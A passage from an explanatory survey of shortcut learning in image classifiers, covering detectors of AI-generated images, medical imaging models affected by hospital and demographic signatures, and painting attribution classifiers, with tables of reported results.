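A detector of AI-generated images learns traces of the process that made its training fakes, even when the real and fake pictures are well matched. *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this artifact bias. The researchers made two sets of fakes from the same photographs, one with an autoencoder and one with SRGAN, a network that restores shrunken pictures. The detector trained on the autoencoder's fakes did better on pictures from diffusion models, while the one trained on SRGAN's fakes did better on pictures from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator.

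Training one detector on both sets did not reliably combine their strengths. Li and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, where a training step that helps with one kind of fake can hurt with the other. The conflict they measured was only mild, with gradients pointing in opposing directions in 14 of 50 batches and nearly unrelated on average. Even so, they got better results by training two specialised networks separately and then combining them.

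Pandey measured how specific these traces can be. A picture that has already come out of a decoder changes very little if someone passes it through the same autoencoder again, whereas a photograph changes more. The score for a picture *v* is

*s*(*v*) = −log(1 − cos(*φ*(*v*), *φ*(*R*(*v*)))),

where *R*(*v*) is the copy, *φ* is a pretrained network's representation, and the cosine is 1 if the two representations point in the same direction. A cosine of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6, and one of 0.999 gives 6.9. High scores suggest a generated picture.

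When Pandey used each generator's exact decoder, this score detected 94% to 100% of the pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, with the threshold set to mislabel 5% of real photographs as generated. With nearly identical versions of those decoders, it detected only 7% to 42%.

Training can make a detector less dependent on the exact decoder. Pandey also trained a small network on photographs and copies of them made by a single autoencoder, and it caught 87.5% of the fakes from GenImage's eight generators. But resizing a picture once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points. People routinely make such changes to pictures online, so a trace that is real evidence of generation can be gone by the time someone checks the picture.

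Detectors of generated images have done worse on recent generators than on older ones. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent detectors that had scored between 91% and 98% on two older benchmarks. The detectors scored between 57% and 83% on pictures from GPT Image2 and between 72% and 81% on pictures from Nano Banana2. One of them also misclassified 80.6% of the real photographs of natural scenes and objects as generated.

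The new generators may not explain the whole drop. The benchmark has only 726 pairs of real and generated pictures per generator, and many of the pictures show receipts, documents or web pages, which older benchmarks mostly lack. Zhang and colleagues also gave all the pictures the same size and file format, then compressed and blurred them, which can weaken the traces that detectors use. Their own detector scored 88% to 96%, depending on the type of content, but they had trained it on half of the pairs, which included pictures from both generators.

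*SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures, also shows large differences between generators. One detector recognised 95.14% of the figures made by a GPT model but only 11.58% of those made by a Banana model. Guillaro and colleagues expect the problem to persist and write that their own method will very likely fail on a generator that works in a completely different way.

### When the trace itself is in dispute

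Once real and generated images match in compression, size and content, detectors mostly rely on traces of the generating process. Researchers disagree about whether that is a success. Chen and colleagues think a detector should learn the decoder's traces, since most diffusion generators end with a decoder. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) treats relying on the same kind of trace as a weakness, because detectors respond to it across the whole image and largely miss generated content added to only one part.

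The criteria in Bell and Wang's survey give conflicting results here too. The trace is a core feature under the causal criterion, because generating the picture produced it. It is doubtful under the generalisation criterion, because using another generator or blurring the picture slightly can remove it. It also fails the human-likeness criterion if people can't see it.

The label "AI-generated" could mean that a picture has passed through a generator's decoder or that it shows something a generator invented. The two usually coincide, but an autoencoder copy of a holiday photograph fits only the first meaning, because it shows a real beach in pixels that a network produced. Both Chen and colleagues and Pandey label such copies as fakes for training. In Pandey's tests, detectors trained only on ordinary generated pictures flagged 15% to 25% of the copies. Leaving the rest unflagged was a mistake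 only under the first meaning.

### What each step requires of the label

To find a shortcut, engineers need someone who can judge whether a cue belongs to the task, but they don't need an outside check on the labels. Anyone who sees that a horse classifier depends on a photographer's tag can object without verifying that each photo shows a horse. File compression is just as easy to reject as a cue. People may disagree about whether traces left by a decoder, or the saturated colours of a sunset, are shortcuts.

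Measuring a shortcut's effect requires correct labels for the exceptions, the images that break the correlation. For a compression shortcut, these are uncompressed photographs and compressed fakes, and researchers can make as many as they like and know each label for certain. If the labels for the exceptions come from the same habits that created the correlation, the test can hide the shortcut. For example, if annotators tend to call any animal in a desert a camel, a classifier that repeats their mistake will score well on cows on sand.

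A test that edits pictures also requires someone to decide the correct label for each edited picture. A cow is still a cow when sand replaces the grass, and a photograph is still a photograph after compression, so a classifier that changes its decision after either edit has made a mistake. The correct label is harder to decide when an editor replaces a picture's background with an AI-generated one, because part of the picture is now generated.

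Removing the shortcut usually requires the same judgement again, to train the classifier. The teacher in counterfactual knowledge distillation, for example, has to decide whether an edited camel is still a camel. The autoencoder copies in Pandey's training set are slightly smoother than the originals, so a detector could learn that smooth pictures are fake. Pandey added photographs blurred to a similar degree and labelled them "real", which was safe because blurring a photograph doesn't make it AI-generated. Without these examples, the detector wrongly flagged 13% to 40% of degraded photographs as fake.

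Methods that only reweight existing pictures, such as Group DRO, don't need labels for edited pictures. But they treat the labels of the exceptions as correct, so disagreement about those labels is still a problem.

When people disagree about a label, the result of even a simple editing test can depend on whose judgment is used. Suppose a classifier calls 100 sunsets beautiful, and two judges, Anna and Ben, agree. An engineer then lowers the colour saturation, and the classifier no longer calls 30 of them beautiful. Anna thinks all 100 are still beautiful, so by her standard the classifier has made 30 mistakes. Ben also thinks 30 are no longer beautiful. If they are the same 30, the classifier has made no mistakes by his standard, but if none of them overlap, it has made 60. Training on Anna's answers would teach the classifier to ignore saturation, while training on Ben's would teach it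 to keep using saturation.

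## How far have shortcuts been removed from medical image classifiers?

Researchers have removed most of the measurable effect of some known shortcuts in medical images. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to find fluid around the lungs on X-rays, using images in which nearly all the patients with fluid were of one sex and nearly all those without it were of the other. When they tested the networks on images with that link reversed, an ordinary network's score fell by 33 points, while the best corrected networks lost 3. Traces of the hospital that made an image are harder to remove. They are present throughout the large pretrained models that many medical classifiers now start from, and erasing them can also erase information about the body. People sometimes disagree about whether a classifier should ignore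 age, sex and race, even when doctors can check its diagnoses.

### How doctors establish the label

A medical label can come from several sources, and some depend on the image more than others:

| Source of the label | Example | How independent of the image is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | A tumour on a CT scan | Independent of the scan, although a pathologist has to interpret the tissue |
| Laboratory test | COVID-19 | Independent, although the test misses some infections |
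| Follow-up | A spot on the lung that hasn't grown in two years | Partly, because doctors often follow it with more scans |
| Radiologist's report | Fluid around the lungs on an X-ray | Depends on the image and on what the radiologist already knew about the patient |

Large X-ray collections take their labels mainly from radiologists' reports, because hospitals already have those reports. For CheXpert, software extracted most of the labels from them. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict the report, including its mistakes. A further test could often confirm the diagnosis, but nobody ran one for most of these images.

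A biopsy is also less independent when the classifier analyses tissue instead of scans, because the pathologist's diagnosis usually comes from the same slide the classifier receives, sometimes supplemented by extra stains or genetic tests. Doctors also take biopsies mainly from patients they already suspect have a tumour. If a shortcut makes a classifier miss tumours in people whose scans look normal, few of those people will have a biopsy result that reveals the mistake.

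### Pneumonia and the hospital

In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana, with labels taken from radiologists' reports. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis.

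The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

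Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what the lungs showed, would have scored an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without it. If someone draws one X-ray of each kind at random, there is about a 73% chance that the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. There is about a 25% chance that both come from the same place, in which case the rule ties them and gets half credit. The total is about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86.

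A network could also identify the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. To test whether a network would use the source to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that pneumonia was either equally common at both sources or ten times as common at one as at the other. The tenfold difference improved performance on new images from those two sources, but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network had used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The hospital may not account for the whole drop from 0.931 to 0.815, however, because the Indiana patients and the way their reports were turned into labels also differed.

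### COVID-19 and the laboratory test

Classifiers can learn shortcuts even when doctors establish the labels without the images. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams combined X-rays of infected patients from one collection with X-rays of other people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied classifiers trained on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Müller and Berens, almost all the positive images in one widely used dataset came from a single source, while the negative ones came from different hospitals and periods. The classifiers learned to use left and right markers, written annotations and patterns at the image borders. Their AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

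Even if laboratory tests diagnose every patient correctly, the combined dataset will still link the disease to the source of the images. Reweighting can't help much if one source supplies nearly all the patients with COVID-19 and hardly any without it, because there are too few exceptions to give more weight. To expose the problem, the researchers had to use images from elsewhere, in which the disease and the source were no longer linked.

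DeGrave and colleagues warned that a classifier may rely on the borders and annotations once the side marker is removed, so removing one cue might not have been enough. Choosing the data more carefully worked better. Classifiers trained on datasets that avoided the link between source and disease performed better at other hospitals, even when those datasets were smaller.

### Separating sex from disease

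Müller and Berens compared methods for removing a known shortcut they could control, the patient's sex. They selected training X-rays from CheXpert so that 95% showed either a man with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or a woman without it. They tested the networks on the original test set, a set where sex and effusion were unrelated, and a set where the link was reversed, so that most patients with effusion were women.

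Each network turned an X-ray into four numbers, two for the disease (*z*₁) and two for the patient's sex (*z*₂). Feature disentanglement means training the network to keep the two kinds of information apart. The researchers did this by minimising

classification error + *λD*(*z*₁, *z*₂),

where *D* measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other and *λ* sets how much that matters. One version of *D*, distance correlation, compares images two at a time. If images that lie far apart in *z*₁ also tend to lie far apart in *z*₂, the penalty is high, and it is zero only if the pairs are independent. Another version, MINE, trains a small extra network to estimate how much information the pairs share. The comparison also included simple rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups, and adversarial training, which penalises a representation when a second classifier can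 predict sex from it.

The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the two disease numbers, where guessing gives 50%:

| Method | AUC, original test set | AUC, link reversed | Sex readable from *z*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
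| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

When the link between sex and effusion was reversed, the ordinary network's AUC was 0.46, meaning it ranked a patient with effusion below one without it slightly more often than above. Its AUC was 0.79 both on the original test set and when sex and effusion were unrelated, so only the reversed test showed how much it depended on sex.

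Distance correlation had almost no effect on its own but worked well with rebalancing. A likely reason is that sex and effusion are linked in the training data, so if *z*₁ describes the disease accurately and *z*₂ describes sex accurately, *z*₁ and *z*₂ must depend on each other too. Rebalancing weakens that link, so the network can keep both kinds of information and still make *z*₁ and *z*₂ independent. This doesn't explain why MINE needed no rebalancing. MINE took much longer, 52 minutes compared with 3 for the combined method.

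With the best methods, AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.85 when the link was reversed. Results varied by 0.03 or 0.04 between training runs, so it's unclear whether any real loss remained. On scans of the retina, the researchers used an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut for drusen, small deposits under the retina. When they reversed that link, AUC fell to 0.74 with ordinary training but was 0.98 with distance correlation and rebalancing, compared with 0.99 on the original scans, which had no noise pattern.

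Rebalancing alone was nearly as accurate on the X-rays and much simpler. It left the patient's sex fairly readable, though, and the test can't show whether that would cause problems at another hospital. The study also covers only one known shortcut at a time, with a label for every training image and small networks without pretraining. The correction methods helped less when the shortcut was more weakly correlated with the disease. On the retinal scans, they clearly helped only when the two matched in about 90% of cases or more.

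### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Tissue slides carry small traces of the hospital they came from, because laboratories cut and stain tissue differently and their scanners reproduce colours differently. Researchers had hoped that pathology models pretrained on very large and varied sets of slides would learn to ignore these differences. Kömen, Dippel and Marienwald (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that the models' representations still contained traces of the hospital, which could cause misclassifications. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of slides to a common standard, didn't remove them.

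de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured the problem in ten models. They used 2,000 small images of tissue from five organs and five medical centres. The organ is a very reliable label, since the hospital knows where the tissue came from. For each image, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated a robustness index:

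*R* = neighbours from the same organ / neighbours from the same centre,

with both counts added up over all the images. If an image typically has 30 neighbours from the same organ and 40 from the same centre, *R* is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI 0.88 and Virchow2 1.2. Virchow2 was the only model above 1, so in the other nine, images lay closer together by centre than by organ.

A simple classifier could identify the medical centre an image came from with 99.3% accuracy using Phikon-v2's representation, compared with 83% for the organ. The centre also affected individual mistakes when each image was labelled by a vote among its nearest neighbours. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of the neighbours that voted for the wrong organ should have come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. These neighbours directly caused the mistakes,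 so information about the centre can affect predictions. But a vote among neighbours uses the whole representation, and a trained last layer might give less weight to the features that identify the centre.

Later work found the same problem in more models. PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced in 2025, tested 20 models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the benchmark's data as 28 types of tissue or cancer from 34 medical centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a revised index where 1 means full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Combining stain normalisation with a correction to the representations did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

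These measurements seem fairly consistent. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models with a new measure and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. Bell and colleagues found much less agreement between shortcut benchmarks, although they ranked removal methods rather than pretrained models.

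### Training the signature away

In *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, Zhang and Luber (2025) tried to remove the hospital signature without changing the pretrained model. They added a small network, called an adapter, that rewrites the model's representation. One classifier predicts the disease from the rewritten representation, and another predicts the hospital. Adversarial training pushes the adapter to make the first classifier more accurate and the second less accurate.

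They tested this on two kinds of breast cancer, with 4,029 small images from four hospitals. The table gives the results for four of the pretrained models:

| Pretrained model | Hospital AUC, before | Hospital AUC, after | Disease AUC, before | Disease AUC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.948 | 0.579 | 0.982 | 0.961 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.965 | 0.674 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.992 | 0.763 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
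| Virchow | 0.910 | 0.494 | 0.983 | 0.973 |

For UNI, predicting the hospital became little better than guessing. Its disease AUC fell from 0.982 to 0.961, which means the share of pairs of positive and negative cases ranked in the wrong order roughly doubled, from 1.8% to 3.9%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.4% to 92.8%, and the results varied enough between test runs that the true loss in diagnostic performance is uncertain. A cruder method that statistically aligned the hospitals' representations lowered UNI's hospital AUC to 0.45, but it also lowered the disease AUC to 0.47, which made UNI useless for diagnosis.

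More of the hospital's signature may remain than these figures indicate. An adapter can make one hospital classifier fail by storing the same information in a form that classifier wasn't trained to detect. Zhang and Luber don't report the convincing test, which is to freeze the adapter and train a new hospital classifier from scratch. With Virchow, their hospital classifier was right only 13% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four hospitals. Accuracy below chance may mean that the adapter changed the hospital information without removing it. Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known methods don't remove information accurately, which is another reason for caution.

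The experiment also made diagnosis easier than it would be in a clinic. Zhang and Luber kept an image only if another pretrained model, CONCH, assigned it the slide's diagnosis with at least 80% confidence. This removed areas of normal tissue from cancer slides, but probably also many difficult images, where losing a little information could matter most. Zhang and Luber claim an advantage at unseen hospitals in their abstract, but they report no results for a hospital left out of training.

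Retraining the pretrained models themselves has helped more consistently. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used contrastive training, which pulls the representations of matching images together and pushes others apart. This raised the PathoROB score of every model in the study, by 0.048 to 0.366. Most of the corrected models scored near 0.9, so those that started with strong signatures gained the most. In one of the benchmark's collections, images with neighbouring representations matched slightly less often by tissue or cancer type after retraining, which suggests that the models lost a little useful information. The scores also remained below 1, so part of the signature was still present.

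### When the site and the anatomy overlap

Brain scans show why erasing a site's signature can do damage. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) studied magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 546 people from six sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple classifier scored 0.948 at identifying the site from a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, and 0.956 from a copy of the network with random weights. The raw scans, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, gave 0.95. No network had to learn the signature, because it was already obvious in the scans.

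The signature might have reflected who was scanned at each site rather than the equipment. Rahbar therefore removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the representations, but the deep layers kept at least 95% of their site score. People at different sites can still differ in unrecorded ways, such as how much they moved in the scanner.

Rahbar then trained a classifier to identify the site, deleted the directions it used, and repeated the process. This did no harm when the network predicted a single label for a whole scan, which requires only a summary of the scan. But it damaged segmentation, the task of outlining the brain's structures, because segmentation depends on detailed anatomy and some of the deleted directions carried information about both the site and the anatomy.

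Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, investigated this overlap with scans from 17 public datasets. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the MRI sequence, the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. Scanner records give this label with near certainty. Within a single dataset, the classifier was 84% to 97% accurate across eight kinds of representation. When they trained it on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth, average accuracy fell to between 44% and 72%.

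One study used four methods, including linear erasure and adversarial training, to remove the dataset's signature from each of eight representations. None of the 32 combinations significantly improved accuracy on new datasets, and seven significantly reduced it. The methods did remove the signature. In 3DINO, a model pretrained on scans of many parts of the body, linear erasure cut accuracy at identifying the dataset from 95% to 10%. But it also cut accuracy at recognising the MRI sequence from 95% to 81%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 94%.

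Luu and Tuchinov's explanation is that the representation encodes the same content differently for each dataset. Suppose it consists of two numbers. In scans from Boston, the first number is high for one sequence and low for another. In scans from Oslo, the first number is the same for both sequences, and only the second distinguishes them. A classifier trained on the Boston scans will use the first number, so it can only guess on the Oslo scans. Subtracting each city's average doesn't help, because the Oslo sequences still differ only in the second number. Erasing whatever distinguishes the cities can remove part of what distinguishes the sequences.

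The site's signature wasn't the main reason these models failed. 3DINO identified the source dataset more accurately than any of the others, yet it also did best on new datasets. A hospital that chose the model from which the source was hardest to identify would have rejected the one that worked best. Sex recognition was a partial exception, since aligning the datasets improved it from 51% to 65% for a set of simple image statistics.

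Scanning the same people on several machines gives stronger evidence about the equipment's effect, because only the scan changes. Luu and Tuchinov cite a study that did this with 20 people and eight scanners. Networks trained with information about anatomy or age were robust to the change of scanner, while networks that had learned from scans without labels were not. Luu and Tuchinov also note that corrections have succeeded where such paired scans exist. Most public collections can't provide this evidence because they contain different people at each site.

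### Age, sex and race

Unlike a hospital's marker, a patient's age is often relevant to a diagnosis. Many cancers are more common in older people, and some diseases affect men and women differently. Networks can also detect attributes that doctors can't easily see. Rahbar recounts that Gichoya and colleagues found a network could tell a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray or CT scan. The confounding factors they measured didn't explain this, and a network could still do it after they heavily degraded the images.

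Researchers can't change a patient's age or sex and retake the same X-ray, so they need another way to test whether a classifier uses these attributes as shortcuts. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) varies how much information about the attribute the network stores. The researchers train many versions of a network to predict both a disease and, for example, the patient's age. Training encourages the shared layers to store information about age in some versions and discourages it in others, to different degrees. The researchers then compare how easily age can be read from each version's shared layers with how unequally that version treats young and old patients.

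Suppose one version of a network stores enough information to estimate a patient's age to within 5 years, and its miss rate is 12 percentage points higher for young patients than for old ones. In a version that can estimate age only to within 10 years, the gap is 8 points, and in one that can estimate it only to within 15 years, the gap is 4. This steady fall suggests that the network had been using age as a shortcut. If the gap stayed at 12 points in every version, the cause would more likely be something else, such as fainter signs of the disease in young people.

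Brown and colleagues applied the test to X-rays and skin photographs and found cases where shortcuts did not explain the unequal performance. Suppressing age would not have fixed those cases. When the test does point to a shortcut, the result isn't conclusive, because discouraging a network from storing age may also remove signs of disease that change with age, and the gap could shrink or grow for that reason. The test also defines the problem as unequal performance, so it could miss a shortcut that harms all age groups equally.

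In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested corrected classifiers on images from new hospitals. They used six collections of chest X-rays as well as images of skin and eyes. They confirmed that the classifiers used demographic shortcuts, and found that several correction methods reduced the differences between groups on data like the training data. But the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest in new settings, where the models whose representations contained the least demographic information tended to be fairer.

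One likely reason is that many corrections adjust a classifier to one hospital's mix of patients. If most young patients at that hospital come from the emergency department, a correction for age may partly correct for the department, and it will be wrong at a hospital where young patients come for routine checks. In Müller and Berens' benchmark, rebalancing and disentanglement performed almost equally well, but disentanglement left much less information about sex. Yang and colleagues' result suggests that this difference might have mattered in data from another hospital.

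Few studies would reveal such a difference. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted pretrained models to medical images. Only 173 (24.5%) had clearly tested the adapted model on independent external data. Only 10 reported whether the model's predicted probabilities were accurate or how uncertain its predictions were. AUC doesn't measure the accuracy of these probabilities, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner causes a model to double the predicted probability of illness for every patient at a hospital, the AUC there stays the same, but many more healthy people may be sent for further tests.

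### What a biopsy can't settle

Suppose a faint shadow on a scan is four times as common in people with a certain cancer as in people without it. The cancer is present in 10% of the 70-year-olds who have this scan and 1% of the 30-year-olds. Among those with the shadow, about 31% of the 70-year-olds and 4% of the 30-year-olds have cancer. A classifier that can estimate age from the scan will give the two groups very different scores for the same shadow, and enough biopsies would confirm that both scores are right.

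One doctor may want the classifier to use age. If the hospital offers a biopsy to everyone whose risk is above 20%, using age spares about 96 healthy young people in every 100 an unnecessary procedure. Another doctor may want the classifier to base its prediction only on the shadow, because the patient's age is already on the form and the doctor plans to consider it separately. If the classifier has also used age without the doctor knowing, age counts twice. The two doctors accept the same biopsy results but disagree about whether age is a core feature or a shortcut.

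A third objection is that the classifier will miss the 4 young people in 100 who have cancer. Doctors can use biopsies to count these missed cases, but not to decide how many unnecessary procedures would be worth accepting to find them. The dispute over race is sharper. A difference in disease rates between groups may come from poverty or poor access to care, and a classifier that learns to expect less disease in people whom doctors have rarely tested would continue the neglect. Even fully accurate biopsies can't correct this if doctors have taken too few from the neglected group.

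Doctors who disagree about whether a classifier should use a patient's age still agree on who has cancer, so their dispute is narrower than the one over a beautiful sunset. They can measure the harm each policy does to young and old patients and compare the results. They may agree to use two classifiers, one that includes age for a screening programme and one that ignores it for a radiologist who reads the patient's age on the form. Engineers can build either one and test it against biopsies, but the hospital has to choose which one it wants.

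## Can shortcuts be ruled out when a classifier says who painted a picture?

Who painted a picture is a matter of fact, but for a painting from 1610 the evidence may be lost. Engineers can test an attribution classifier for particular shortcuts, such as relying on the source of the photographs. They can't rule out all shortcuts, because the labels they train and test on are mostly experts' opinions.

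### Labels that experts supply

The Center for Art Law's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (2025) lists three traditional kinds of evidence: scientific analysis, provenance (the record of who owned a painting) and connoisseurship (an expert's judgement by eye). A contract can show who painted a picture, and a pigment invented after a painter's death can rule that painter out. Laboratory tests help much less in telling painters from their assistants. Peter Paul Rubens (1577–1640), for example, ran a large workshop in Antwerp. The art historian Nils Büttner, who chairs the Centrum Rubenianum, the leading authority on Rubens, points out in CODART's *On AI and Connoisseurship* (2023) that such tests don't help when master and assistants use the same ready-primed panels and paint from the same pot. Rubens charged twice as much for his own work as for his workshop's, and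 today the price difference can be ten-thousandfold.

The workshop also makes the label itself unclear. Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* that scholars have long debated whether a painting counts as a Rubens if he designed it and an assistant painted most of it. A film of the workshop could show who painted each part, but it wouldn't settle the debate, because scholars disagree about what "by Rubens" means.

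Expert attributions also change. Ludwig Burchard was the leading Rubens scholar of his day, but the standard catalogue of Rubens's work has since demoted more than 60 of his attributions, according to a campaign group quoted by Cascone in *The National Gallery's Prized Peter Paul Rubens Painting Is Actually a Fake*. Harris (2025), in *Did AI just authenticate a version of one of Rubens's most famous works?*, describes a fragment of a painting called *The Bath of Diana* that Rubens scholars reportedly listed as authentic in the 1990s and questioned in 2016. Someone training a classifier in the 1990s could have labelled the fragment a genuine Rubens.

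If experts tend to wrongly reject a painter's rough early works, a classifier trained on their labels can learn the same error, and a test that uses those labels won't reveal it.

### From patches to a verdict

Engineers start with photographs of an artist's genuine works and a contrast set of photographs of works by other people. They cut each photograph into patches, train a network to classify which set a patch comes from, and average its scores over a whole painting. This gives them thousands of training examples from a few hundred paintings or fewer, and makes the network use details such as brushstrokes. Afifi and colleagues used 85 works by Rubens and 56 by others. Their patches of 512 × 512 pixels, at 5 pixels per millimetre, each cover about 10 cm by 10 cm of the painting.

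A network can separate the two sets without learning anything about the painter's hand:

| Where a shortcut can enter | What the network might learn |
|---|---|
| Source of the photograph | Traces of one museum's camera or file compression |
| Resolution | Blur in photographs of very large paintings |
| Varnish and restoration | A yellow tint, or a restorer's retouching |
| Subject | That the painter made portraits and the others made landscapes |
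| Choice of contrast set | Features of a period or school that any good imitator would copy |

The computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal and his co-author Finnefrock warned in *Is AI really ready to solve the problems that have had art historians stumped?* (2021) that a network can easily detect compression or lens distortion in a photograph, and might reject a painting just because of the device that captured it. Büttner gives an example involving resolution. The best available image of Rubens's six-metre-high *Great Last Judgement* has about 30 pixels per square centimetre of canvas, whereas Afifi and colleagues' standard works out at 2,500. Enlarging the image wouldn't restore the missing detail. If only the genuine set contained such huge paintings, a classifier could learn to treat blur as a sign of Rubens.

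A painting's subject matter has already caused classifiers to fail. In *A Neural Network Looks at Leonardo's(?) Salvator Mundi*, Frank and Frank (2020) report that their classifiers for Rembrandt's portraits misclassified his religious scenes, and that their classifiers for Van Gogh's landscapes couldn't tell a genuine self-portrait from a forgery.

### How the contrast set changes the answer

Schaerf, Popovici and Postma (2023), in *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers*, measured the effect of the contrast set on a classifier for Van Gogh. Two of the three worked for Art Recognition, a Swiss company that sells such analyses. They began with 654 images of genuine works and a contrast set of 69 imitations and 600 paintings by artists with similar styles, such as Cézanne and Matisse. They then replaced the contrast set with 137 imitations and no similar artists. The table gives the percentage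 of paintings that two networks classified correctly:

| Network | Contrast set | Genuine works | Imitations | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | Imitations and similar artists | 95.4 | 52.7 | 97.5 |
| Swin-Tiny | Imitations and similar artists | 91.2 | 52.6 | 95.4 |
| EfficientNet | Imitations only | 95.6 | 73.2 | – |
| Swin-Tiny | Imitations only | 87.5 | 84.2 | – |

When trained with the first contrast set, EfficientNet classified 92.5% of all the paintings correctly but accepted almost half the imitations as genuine. It had mostly learned to tell Van Gogh from Cézanne, a distinction that rarely matters when a Van Gogh's authenticity is in doubt. Using only imitations as the contrast set made both EfficientNet and Swin-Tiny much better at catching them, although Swin-Tiny also rejected more genuine works.

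Some of that improvement may come from a shortcut. The researchers took 68 more images from auction archives to fill the second contrast set, so about half the imitations came from such archives, which may have supplied few of the genuine works. The networks could have learned to recognize auction photographs. Schaerf and colleagues call for methods unaffected by differences in camera and resolution.

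The choice of comparison pictures also affects the score of a single disputed painting. Frank and Frank trained classifiers on 12 works by Leonardo da Vinci and several random selections of works by other artists. They applied seven of the classifiers to *Salvator Mundi*, which sold as a Leonardo for a record price. All seven had recognised both test works labelled as Leonardos, but their scores for *Salvator Mundi* ranged from 0.55 to 0.93. The classifiers that wrongly accepted more paintings by other artists tended to give it higher scores. An owner who saw only the 0.93 would be misled about how certain the result was.

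### A classifier that recognises only the photographer

Suppose a team collects 200 genuine works by one painter, all photographed by the same museum, and 200 works by other people, all from auction catalogues. It holds back 40 of each for testing. A network could ignore the paintings and use only the sharpness and compression of the files to recognise the museum's photographs. If it labelled 38 of the 40 test images in each group correctly, it would score 95%, the same as a network that recognises the painter's brushwork 95% of the time.

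Cutting the photographs into patches doesn't help, because every patch carries the same traces. Nor does keeping all the patches of a painting together when dividing the data, since the new paintings come from the same two sources. The team needs pictures that break the link:

| Test pictures | Accuracy if the network uses only the source | Accuracy if it uses only brushwork |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine works, museum photographs | 95% | 95% |
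| Other works, auction photographs | 95% | 95% |
| Genuine works, auction photographs | 5% | 95% |
| Other works, museum photographs | 5% | 95% |

These pictures may not be hard to find. The museum probably owns and has photographed works by other painters, and some of its genuine works may have been auctioned.

The best test uses two photographs of the same painting, one from each source. If the team has such pairs for 30 genuine works, the network that uses only the source will classify the two photographs differently for about 27 of them. A network that uses brushwork should rarely do so, and one that uses both will fall in between. The team doesn't need to know who made the paintings, since both photographs in a pair show the same person's work.

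Photographs from before and after a cleaning can test for varnish in the same way, although a restorer who removes or adds paint may also change the evidence of who painted the picture. No such pairs exist for subject, because they would require Rembrandt, for example, to repaint one of his portraits as a religious scene. Engineers therefore have to balance the subjects in the two sets and test on each subject separately.

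### *Samson and Delilah*

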